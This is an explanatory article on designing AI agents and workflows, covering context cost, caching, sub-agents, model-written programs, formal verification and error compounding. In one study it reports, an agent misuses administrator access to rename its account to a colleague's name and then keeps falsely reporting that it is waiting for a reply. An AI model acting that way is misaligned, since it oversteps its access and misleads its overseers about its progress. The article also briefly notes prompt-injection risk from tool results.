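1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,000 × (50 × 51) / 2 = 1,275,000 input tokens

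The context contains only 50,000 tokens at the end, but the model has processed most of them many times. Doubling the run to 100 steps almost quadruples the total number of tokens processed, to 5,050,000.

The growth is uneven because some tool results are much longer than others. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) measured this growth for an agent that compared eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The agent's five calls processed 1,058, 166,043, 168,242, 332,821 and 335,279 tokens, or about a million in total. Each jump came when the agent opened four documents at once. By the end, the documents made up 96% of the context, although the agent had already taken notes on them. A model with a window of 200,000 tokens could not have made the fourth call.

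A larger window would postpone that problem, but models also become less accurate at recalling information as the context gets longer. Anthropic reports that this happens with every model, though more gradually with some.

### Caching and summarising

Providers reduce the cost of repeated text by caching, which means storing the computation for a prompt and reusing it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits an agent loop well because the loop only adds text at the end. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists input for Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens, so the 50-step run would cost $5.10 in input without caching. Storing a token for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, and reusing it costs 0.05 times. With caching, the run stores 50,000 tokens and reuses 1,225,000, so its input would cost about $0.50. On many of the company's other models, reuse costs 0.1 times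 the input price, and the run would cost as much as 185,000 uncached input tokens.

According to OpenAI, caching makes computation grow in proportion to the length of the run rather than its square. The bill doesn't fall quite as much, because Anthropic charges for reused tokens again at each call. The saving also depends on an exact match. An early version of Codex sometimes listed its tools in a different order from one call to the next, which made the stored work useless. The cache may also expire while an agent waits an hour for a member of staff to approve a refund.

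Caching makes a long context cheaper but doesn't shorten it. A harness can shorten it through compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Codex does this automatically when the context passes a set limit. When Isabella He repeated the document task with a limit of 180,000 tokens, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced the history, and the next call processed only 5,635 tokens.

She then searched the summary for six details. It contained all three main facts, such as which vertebrate used in ageing research has the shortest life, but none of the three figures from the documents' appendix tables. This was a small test of a single run, and she chose the details to illustrate the difference. The test was also lenient, since for one fact she only checked whether the number "18" appeared somewhere in the text. But it illustrates a basic difficulty, since the model has to write the summary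 before anyone knows which details later steps will need.

For tool results, a harness can use a simpler method: deleting the text of old results while keeping a record that the model made the calls. In a demonstration with three documents, clearing two of them reduced the history from 128,740 tokens to 43,060. This works for information that the tool can supply again, such as a document, but is less suitable for information that changes, such as the stock level at the time of an order. An agent can also write notes to a file outside the context and read them later, but the notes, like a summary, contain only what seemed important at the time. Clearing and summarising both change an earlier part of the prompt, so the provider has to reprocess the text after the change and store it again.

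### Delegating to sub-agents

A controlling model can also give part of the task to a sub-agent, which is another agent loop with its own context. The model starts the sub-agent with a tool call, which returns the sub-agent's report. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

Suppose the work in the 50-step example divides into five independent parts of ten steps each. Each sub-agent processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 tokens, or 275,000 for all five. The controlling model adds a few thousand to assign the work and read the reports. The total is less than a quarter of the original 1,275,000, and the sub-agents can work at the same time. The saving disappears if each part depends on the one before, or if the sub-agents have to read the same material.

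In a parallel workflow, the developer decides how many calls there are and what each one does. In Anthropic's research system, the controlling model decides both after processing the question. It plans the research, creates as many sub-agents as the plan requires and gives each one a task. When their reports arrive, it either writes the answer or creates more sub-agents. In early versions, it wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now prompts the controlling model to give each sub-agent an objective, a report format, advice on sources and clear limits to its task.

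On Anthropic's internal research test, a system in which Claude Opus 4 directed Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. These models date from 2025, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from how Opus 4 divided the work. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with 4 times for a single agent. On a separate test of web research, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. In Anthropic's example, the system with sub-agents could name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, but a single agent couldn't. A fixed program could have divided that task just as well by running one search per company.

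### Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents, and its current version lets an agent delegate work to sub-agents, a feature in beta. The developer defines an agent by choosing a model, writing a prompt and listing its tools, and Anthropic runs the loop. *Multiagent orchestration* describes two kinds of sub-agent. The developer can define up to 20 in advance, each with its own model, prompt and tools. The controlling agent can also define new ones when it delegates work, and these use the controlling agent's model and tools. Both kinds are available unless the developer turns one off, so by default the number and roles of the sub-agents depend on the model's output.

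The service allows up to 25 sub-agents in a session at a time, and they can't create their own sub-agents. Each has a separate context, but they all share files and stored credentials. A sub-agent keeps its history after reporting, so the controlling agent can ask it follow-up questions. OpenAI offers a similar service, with a default limit of six sub-agents at once. OpenAI recommends keeping short tasks and steps that depend on each other in the main agent.

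Anthropic lets developers restrict a sub-agent they define themselves, for example to a single outside service. They can't restrict one that the controlling agent defines during a run, except by turning off that option. A shop that uses the default settings could therefore have sub-agents that can use the payment tool, even though nobody there decided to allow it.

The controlling agent can also write a program that runs many other agents in the background. The developer can cap the cost of a session, and these programs pause when the session reaches the cap. But the model decides whether to start one, guided only by the prompt. Anthropic suggests instructing the agent to describe its plan and wait for the user's approval before starting one, but warns that "nothing enforces this", because the service has no approval step at that point.

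### Tasks whose steps nobody can list

The main argument for letting a model control the steps is that for some tasks nobody can list them beforehand. When a program crashes, which file to open first depends on the error message, and where to look next depends on what that file contains. Anthropic gives programming as an example because the task determines how many files to change and what changes to make. Research is similar, since one source may lead to another that the researcher didn't know about. A developer could write a workflow with the stages "investigate, repair, test", but it wouldn't specify the steps of the investigation, which may be most of the work.

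This argument is weaker for tasks that seem open-ended only because nobody has studied them. After seeing the kettle case, a developer could add a branch for replacements in an afternoon. If a few dozen branches cover nearly all refund requests and staff handle the rest, the shop gains little from an agent. An agent has a clearer advantage when new kinds of cases arrive faster than developers can write branches.

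Even when the path is unpredictable, an agent is a good choice only if it can find out whether its last step worked. Programming agents can run automated tests and use the results to correct their work, which is one reason Anthropic considers them particularly promising. The other use it singles out is customer support, where conversations are hard to predict but code can carry out actions such as refunds. Microsoft's documentation calls model control powerful when the right path depends on the conversation and a liability when the process itself has rules. The kettle case includes both situations. The shop couldn't have predicted that the customer would ask for a refund on a free replacement, but it knew before she wrote that no refund should exceed the price she had paid.

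## Programs that a model writes before they run

A shop that knows its refund rules in advance can write a program for them, or it can have a model write one. The model receives the refund policy and the tool descriptions, and replies with code such as this:

```
order = look_up_order(order_number)
if days_since(order.purchase_date) <= 30:
    pay_refund(order, order.price)
    send_message(customer, "We have refunded your order.")
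else:
    send_message(customer, "The time limit has passed.")
```

If customers enter the order number in a form, this program can handle every request without calling a model.

Developers use model-written control flow in three forms. A model can write a whole workflow before any case arrives, and the workflow then handles all of them. An agent in the middle of a task can write a script that makes many tool calls in one run, then read the output and continue. A model can also write a function for one recurring step, and the surrounding software keeps the function only if it passes tests.

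### Whole workflows on 650 business procedures

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost when a model writes the whole workflow in advance. The researchers collected 650 procedures from the automation company Workato, each with a working program as the reference. The procedures use 64 tools for services such as Slack, Salesforce and Google Sheets. For each procedure, they prepared several cases with different inputs and sometimes a failing tool, for a total of 3,220.

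In one mode, the model received a description of the procedure and the tools, and wrote a complete workflow without seeing any case. That workflow then ran on all the procedure's cases, about five on average. In the other mode, the model handled each case separately in a loop like ReAct, one tool call at a time. Both modes had the same tools, simulated services and scoring. Half of the main score depended on whether a run made the right changes, such as creating a record, and no others. The other half measured how closely the run followed the reference procedure, including the order of its steps, since a company may require an approval before a payment.

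| Model | Workflow written in advance (%) | Step by step (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.11 | 50.78 | 40.67 |
| GPT-4o | 28.09 | 50.12 | 22.03 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.23 | 62.16 | 42.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Thinking | 51.76 | 66.88 | 15.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 Thinking | 59.88 | 68.41 | 8.53 |

Step-by-step control was more accurate for every model. The accuracy gap was 79% smaller for Claude Opus 5 Thinking, the version of Opus 5 that reasons at length before it answers, than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the gap was wider for GLM-5.2 than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it narrowed in only two of five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family.

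The 79% also depends on the choice of score. Liu and colleagues report a stricter score that counts a case only if both the changes and the final output are right. On that score, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 4.32% with workflows and 30.06% step by step, while Claude Opus 5 Thinking got 32.33% and 55.31%. The gap between the two methods fell only from about 26 points to 23. A company that cares mainly about the end result would still lose a lot of accuracy by having even the strongest of these models write the workflow in advance.

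Writing workflows in advance would save many model calls. Across the three models whose usage the researchers compared in their main results, step-by-step control used 23.2 times as many calls on average and generated 3.64 times as many tokens. The ratio of calls depends on how often each workflow runs. Claude Opus 5 Thinking needed 650 calls to write the workflows and 11,964 to handle the cases one by one, or 3.7 per case. With 1,000 cases per procedure instead of five, step-by-step control would have needed about 2.4 million calls, while writing the workflows would still have needed 650.

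### Why the workflows scored lower

A step-by-step agent sees the concrete inputs of the case and the tool results, while a model that writes a workflow in advance sees neither, so the gap between them can't be attributed to feedback alone. To test the effect of the inputs, Liu and colleagues gave them to six models before each wrote its workflow. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 22.35% to 22.18%, and the gap stayed at about 31 points, so the inputs on their own explain little of it. The test doesn't separate the effect of seeing tool results from the effect of deciding one step at a time.

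Much of the gap comes from workflows that never produced a run to score. Across 31 models, this happened in 70.7% of cases with workflows and 0.5% with step-by-step control, and each such case counted as zero. Average accuracy was 13.8% with workflows and 46.4% with step-by-step control. Among the cases that did run, the workflows' accuracy works out at about 47%, almost the same as step-by-step control. This comparison favours the workflows, because those that ran were probably for easier procedures. The share of workflows that produced no run to score was 60.9% for procedures with one or two tool calls and 82.0% for those with six or more.

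Most of the faults that models later repaired were in the details of tool calls. A workflow has to state in advance where each input comes from, for example "the customer number in the result of step 2". If the model gets the name or type of that field wrong, the workflow is invalid. An agent in a loop has the actual result in its context and can copy the number from there.

Liu and colleagues found three ways to narrow the gap:

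- Six models built the workflow one step at a time, while a validator accepted or rejected each addition. They saw no inputs or results from any case. Accuracy rose by 9.98 points on average, although the effect ranged from a gain of 24.5 points to a loss of 6.9.
- Eight models received a record of how their workflow had run, including errors, and revised it over three rounds. All of them improved, by 6.18 points on average. When the feedback came from only two cases per procedure, accuracy on the other cases still rose by 6.13 points, so the models had not just tailored the workflows to the cases they saw.
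- Training five models on 3,000 other workflows raised accuracy by 12.18 points on average.

The middle method needs less trial and error than it seems to. For the three models analysed in detail, 92.6% of the gain came from turning invalid workflows into valid ones. Sending back only the validator's errors, without running anything, achieved about three quarters of the total gain. None of these methods made workflows perform as well as step-by-step control. Training raised the workflow score of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 28.57% to 41.96%, but the untrained model scored 53.31% with step-by-step control.

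All of this concerns procedures that a company has already defined and runs repeatedly. For open-ended work, a model often can't write the whole workflow in advance, for the same reason a developer can't.

### Scripts within an agent's task

Even in open-ended work, some stretches are predictable. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding out which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. An ordinary agent requests each person's expenses, more than 2,000 lines enter its context, and the model has to add them up. With a feature called programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script instead:

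1. The developer marks the tools that scripts may call.
2. The model writes a Python script that uses these tools as functions.
3. The script runs in a sandbox and pauses at each tool call while the developer's software runs the tool.
4. The result goes to the script and stays out of the model's context.
5. When the script ends, its final output enters the context, and the model chooses what to do next.

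In the example, the script fetches the expenses, adds them up, compares them with the limits and prints the names of the two or three people who overspent. The model receives about 1 kilobyte of text instead of 200.

Code determines what happens while the script runs, and the model regains control when it ends. Every tool call passes through the developer's software, so any limits built into the tools still apply. But the model can't react to an unexpected result while the script is running. If it writes a script to pay 20 refunds and the third order is a free replacement, the script continues unless it contains a branch for that case.

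The savings depend heavily on the task. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it reported that average token use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297, while accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports 38% fewer billed input tokens on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, at the same accuracy. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, scores didn't change and the cost rose by about 8%. Each turn in that benchmark needs only one or two tool calls, so the script adds overhead without replacing any model calls. Scripts would suit a shop that has to check 500 orders after a product recall better than a conversation with a customer about a leaking kettle.

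Scripts can also reduce the number of tokens that tool descriptions use. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes agents that use code to reach tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services. These agents can load only the descriptions they need, which in one example cut usage from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Cloudflare reported similar findings and calls the method "Code Mode".

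Tool results also pose a security risk because they reach the script as text, and Anthropic warns that text from outside sources may contain commands. If the script runs a customer's message as code, the customer could control what runs next.

### Functions that have to pass tests

An agent usually discards a script after one use. Qi and colleagues propose a way to keep useful code. A model writes a new function, and the program adds it only once it passes the calling code's tests. The function then runs like any other. An agent could instead record what it has learned in notes, but the model would have to process them again in each run and might not follow them.

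In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) recorded the inputs and outputs of steps that a model had been performing, then had a strong model write several Python functions to replace each step. Their software ran each function on the recorded cases, picked the best and returned its failures to the strong model for another round. A function can decline a case by returning nothing, and the program then calls the original model instead. A wrong answer is worse because it doesn't trigger this fallback. The researchers therefore kept a function only if it gave few wrong answers on held-out cases. They tested the method on hand-written workflows for 13 benchmarks, and in 7 of them at least one function met this standard.

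They also had models write whole workflows. On eight tasks, including murder mysteries, trip planning and medical calculations, the results were as follows:

| Who determines the steps | Average score | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written workflow | 0.55 | $0.49 |
| ReAct loop with the same tools | 0.44 | $1.15 |
| Model-written workflow with the same tools | 0.67 | $0.57 |

Here the workflows beat the loop, which is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the model had far more help. Its prompt contained tool calls from successful runs and examples of good workflows for other tasks, and the software tested each attempt on training cases. In *AgentOrch*, the basic comparison allowed one attempt and no testing.

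The average also hides large differences between tasks. On trip planning, the model-written workflow scored 0.97 and the hand-written one 0.21, but on medical formulas the model-written workflow scored 0.70 and the hand-written one 0.81. Kumar and colleagues found that three of the eight tasks could be solved without a model, and that the generated programs solved them that way. These programs, some of them hundreds of steps long, extracted the facts by matching patterns in the text and then searched for a solution, without using the tools the designers had provided. Most also worked on new cases.

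Such a shortcut is fine for a puzzle, but a shop might need the program to use its policy tool so that policy changes take effect immediately. A program that had copied last year's time limit into its code would pass every test on last year's cases, and someone would have to read the code to discover the copied limit. Kumar and colleagues leave the auditing of such programs to further research.

### How far checking can go

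The main advantage of writing the program first is that people can examine it before it runs. A shop can read the refund program, run it on last year's requests with the payment tool switched off, and compare the results with what staff decided. After changing the program, the shop can run the same requests again. With an agent, the shop can examine test runs but can't read the steps in advance.

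Automatic checks can find many faults before a program runs. In *AgentOrch*, models repaired 641 invalid workflows during the revision rounds, and the validator could have detected the original fault in each one before it ran. But a validator checks only the form of a workflow, and tests cover only the cases that someone tries.

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to establish that a program has some property for every permitted input, and a separate program checks the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing these proofs suits language models because their mistakes do little harm. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it.

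Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report on the project, Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that the compiled code met them. The proof checker Rocq then verified the proofs.

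The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that testing had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected software.

The guarantees are narrow, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs were also for existing libraries, not workflows that a model had just written. A refund program with the same guarantee could still pay the wrong people.

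To prove that the program pays the right recipients, someone would have to state precisely who they are. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz makes this point about verification in general and adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the software.

A model may find far fewer bugs when it has to work out for itself what the software should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 source code containing 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. When the researchers supplied the rule, the two best methods found 20 and 21 of the bugs. When the model had to infer the rule from the code, the same methods found 11 and 8. With the first method, the later Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 without the rule. It may have remembered some of them, since recent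 models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. In any case, the rules for a refund may be in a policy document or the habits of the staff rather than in the code.

### The same mistake every time

The short refund program shown earlier wrongly counts the 30 days from purchase, when the shop's policy counts them from delivery. The program will never crash, and it will pass any test in which the parcel arrived quickly and the customer complained soon afterwards. But if a parcel takes three weeks to arrive, the customer has only nine days left to claim.

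Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 requests a year fall between the two deadlines, and the program wrongly refuses all of them. An agent that decides 5% of all requests wrongly makes 500 mistakes, but it decides most of those 200 requests correctly. The program's mistakes all affect the same kind of customer, perhaps people who live far from the warehouse, and applying again doesn't help them.

A developer can correct the date in one line, and the correction then applies to every later request. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and the refusals it causes look like ordinary refusals of late claims. People can find it by comparing the code with the policy or by looking into complaints, if they can keep up with the amount of code that models write.

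## Predictability

The refund program that counts its 30 days from purchase treats the same request in the same way every time, and anyone at the shop can read which steps it may take. But nobody there expects it to refuse customers whose parcels took three weeks to arrive. Whether such a program is predictable depends on which of four properties the word refers to:

| Property | Meaning | Does fixed control flow secure it? |
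|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same input and state always lead to the same steps and output | Only in the steps that don't call a model |
| Consistency | Repeated runs of the same task end in similar ways | In part, because the model's replies still vary |
| Known steps | Someone can list beforehand which steps can occur, and in what order | Yes |
| Known failures | Someone can tell which cases the system will get wrong | No, although it makes testing easier |

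A system can have one of these properties without another. An agent that words its letters differently each time but always pays the right amount is consistent but not deterministic. If its model were fully deterministic, the agent would take the same steps whenever it received the same message in the same circumstances, but nobody could list those steps before the first run.

### What fixed control flow secures

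Google's refund graph shows that no payment will come before the model's decision, but it doesn't determine what the model will decide. If the model finds a customer eligible in one run and ineligible in the next, the customer is paid only in the first, even though both runs follow the graph. A workflow whose outcome depends on a model call can therefore produce results as inconsistent as an agent's.

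The developer of an agent knows its tools and limits but not the sequence of actions it will take, and a general tool such as a web browser allows actions that nobody thought of. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, and then start a server with it. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A developer could not have foreseen this from a list of the agent's tools.

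### Why replies vary at zero temperature

A developer might try to remove the variation by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how the software samples from the model's probabilities. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. In practice it often doesn't, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, September 2025) explains why.

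Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. If a program starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so each user's reply depends slightly on everyone else's traffic. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the parts of a processor finish their work at unpredictable times. Horace He found that this isn't the cause, since the operations that a model uses to produce text normally give identical results when they run again on identical data.

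These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. The software may then pick a different token, and the rest of the reply follows from that token. In a test at zero temperature, 1,000 requests to a Qwen model with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the software kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, keeping the order fixed increased the time to generate 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

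In a workflow, a difference in the model's output between runs may only change the wording of a letter. In an agent, it can change the next tool call, whose result then enters the context for all later steps. Deterministic software would let engineers repeat a run exactly, but it would help less with new cases, because two customers rarely send identical messages and a deterministic model could still treat "my kettle leaks" and "water comes out of my kettle" differently.

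### The category-error argument

Qi and colleagues, who call it a category error to put a model in charge of loops and branches, think that better models can't solve the problem. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some operations, such as looping, branching and putting steps in order, are correct only if the system executes them exactly as specified. Others, such as summarising a text, have no single correct output.
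2. A model's output is always a sample from a probability distribution, and this includes the output that determines the next step.
3. Any decision made by sampling has some chance of being wrong.
4. The chance of a fully correct run therefore falls as the number of decisions grows.
5. Code executes a loop or a branch exactly as written, every time, so only code can guarantee that a system follows a procedure.

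For example, a job might involve fetching eight web pages, summarising each and writing a report. A three-line loop will fetch every page once, whereas a model controlling the job might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or start the report too early.

The fourth step uses simple arithmetic. Suppose a run has *N* steps, each independently correct with probability *p*, and any error makes the run fail. The run then succeeds with probability *p^N*, which is about 0.37 when *p* = 0.99 and *N* = 100.

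| Chance that a step is correct | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents in general. It argues that agents with a small error rate per step perform reliably on short tasks but almost certainly fail on long ones.

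Qi and colleagues also describe the limits of some common remedies. An agent can review its work and try again, but whether it does so depends on the model's output, which may also be wrong. It can make a plan first, but the plan may contain the error, and the system will follow it anyway. A schema can ensure that the model names a valid next step, but not that the step is the right one. They add that models follow long lists of rules less well than short ones, and that rules about order, such as running a code checker before saving a change, tend to fail first. The studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better.

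### Do errors really compound?

A model that samples can still choose the right step almost every time if nearly all the probability is on that step. A deterministic model can choose the wrong step, and it will then repeat the error whenever the same situation arises. The argument therefore depends on the error rate rather than on sampling itself, and the error rate varies with the model and the task. Reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises the chance of a correct 100-step run from 37% to 99%, as the table shows.

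Qi and colleagues would answer, correctly, that 99% is still not a guarantee, which matters if a single failure is unacceptable. But the program they prefer doesn't guarantee a correct result either. It removes errors in choosing the steps, but the model can still make errors within a step. For example, the loop will fetch all eight pages, but if each summary has a 95% chance of being accurate and the errors are independent, all eight will be accurate only 66% of the time.

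The formula also assumes that every error is fatal, but an agent that fetches a page twice only wastes a little time, and one that misses a page may notice when it writes the report. Wang and colleagues use a simple model of a long run to show how much repair could matter. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs an error, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step. These rates are invented for illustration, and the actual benefit depends on how often real agents recover.

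*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%. A mistake counted only if it took the agent off every path that could still lead to a solution, so agents probably recover from errors in general more often than the 30.5% figure suggests. Programming agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway because the software environment gave them detailed feedback, while agents operating a computer tended to notice a mistake and remain stuck.

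Wang and colleagues had a Claude model read the complete traces of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of these runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that many agents had the information they needed to correct themselves. Since the sample included only failures, it can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

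The formula's remaining assumption, that steps are independent, is clearly false. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Hard tasks might explain part of this, because they cause several errors in the same run. But errors in the context can also cause further errors. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, a model's accuracy on later steps fell after researchers inserted wrong answers into its record of earlier steps.

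This means *p^N* can underestimate how many runs will be free of errors. Suppose a step has a 5% chance of being wrong at the start of a run or after a correct step, and a 60% chance after a wrong one. In runs of 20 steps, about 10% of all steps will be wrong. If errors were independent, 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of runs would be free of errors. The real share is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, because the errors cluster in fewer runs, which contain more errors each. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, similarly calls independent compounding a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It describes a pattern in which runs either go well or go badly wrong, for reasons that researchers can't yet reliably predict.

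The argument's final step is correct that only code can guarantee a procedure is followed, but the procedure itself may be wrong. Because of how they are written, Google's graph will never email a customer whose claim it refuses, and the shop's program will always count from the wrong date. A shop can also guarantee one rule without fixing the whole sequence of steps in code, for example by putting the policy check inside the payment tool.

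The argument is therefore strongest for procedures whose steps must always run in a known order. For other work, it is a reason to measure error rates and recovery, but it doesn't show that an agent will do worse than a program.

### A million steps without an error

Code can also counter compounding errors by calling a model several times for each step and comparing the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks has 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the full list of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with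 more.

Meyerson and colleagues used code to split the puzzle into single moves. Each model call receives a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The code repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then passes the position in that answer to the next call. The model is always a subroutine, and no call has to process a long history.

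Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes are for the same answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins a step is

*p^k* / (*p^k* + (1 − *p*)*^k*)

For *p* = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1, and each additional vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 99. The chance of a perfect run is the chance of winning one step, raised to the power of 1,048,575.

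| Required lead *k* | Odds that a step comes out right | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.99 |

This improvement requires few extra calls. A lead of three takes about 3.1 calls per step on average and a lead of four about 4.1, because the first few votes nearly always agree. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

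The actual test used a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Voting among calls to the same model helps less when the calls make the same errors. In the test, more steps started with two wrong votes than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding replies that were very long or had the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Shared errors also occur outside puzzles. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave an inaccurate estimate of how often they would all fail.

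The Towers of Hanoi is also an unusually favourable task because it has a known algorithm. The researchers put the strategy into every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Under that strategy, each position has exactly one correct next move, so code can count votes by checking whether the answers are identical. The current position contains everything the next call needs, and all the steps are of the same kind. The researchers could measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the right answers. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program would solve the puzzle without any model calls. They chose the puzzle to test whether a system can execute many steps, and they leave open how to handle tasks where a model has to find the strategy or where nobody knows the number of steps.

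For the shop, voting might work well for identifying which order a customer's message refers to, since the answer is a number and the votes are easy to compare. It would help much less when a message fits two orders equally well, because all the votes could be for the more recent order when the customer meant the other.

### How consistent agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks, excluding 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

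The researchers calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, use them in a similar order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up after technical faults, changes in data formats or tool interfaces, and rewording of the task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both |
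| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Each task's score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The overall score is the average across tasks. On a single task, an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs gets (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. One that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, because its outcome is certain.

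The score is therefore meant to measure something separate from accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. The first scores 1 if it always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, while the second scores 0.04 if it has a 60% chance on every task. A shop could give the first agent only the kinds of request it handles well, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

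With only five runs per task, the score tends to be too high because a few runs may agree by chance. A task with a true success rate of 80% would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found that outcomes were inconsistent across all the models, and agents often failed to repeat a success. An agent with an 80% success rate is almost certain to solve a task at least once in five attempts, but has only a 33% chance of solving it all five times.

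Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Their use of computing resources also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. One proposed explanation is that larger models may have more ways to solve a task, which would make their runs differ more.

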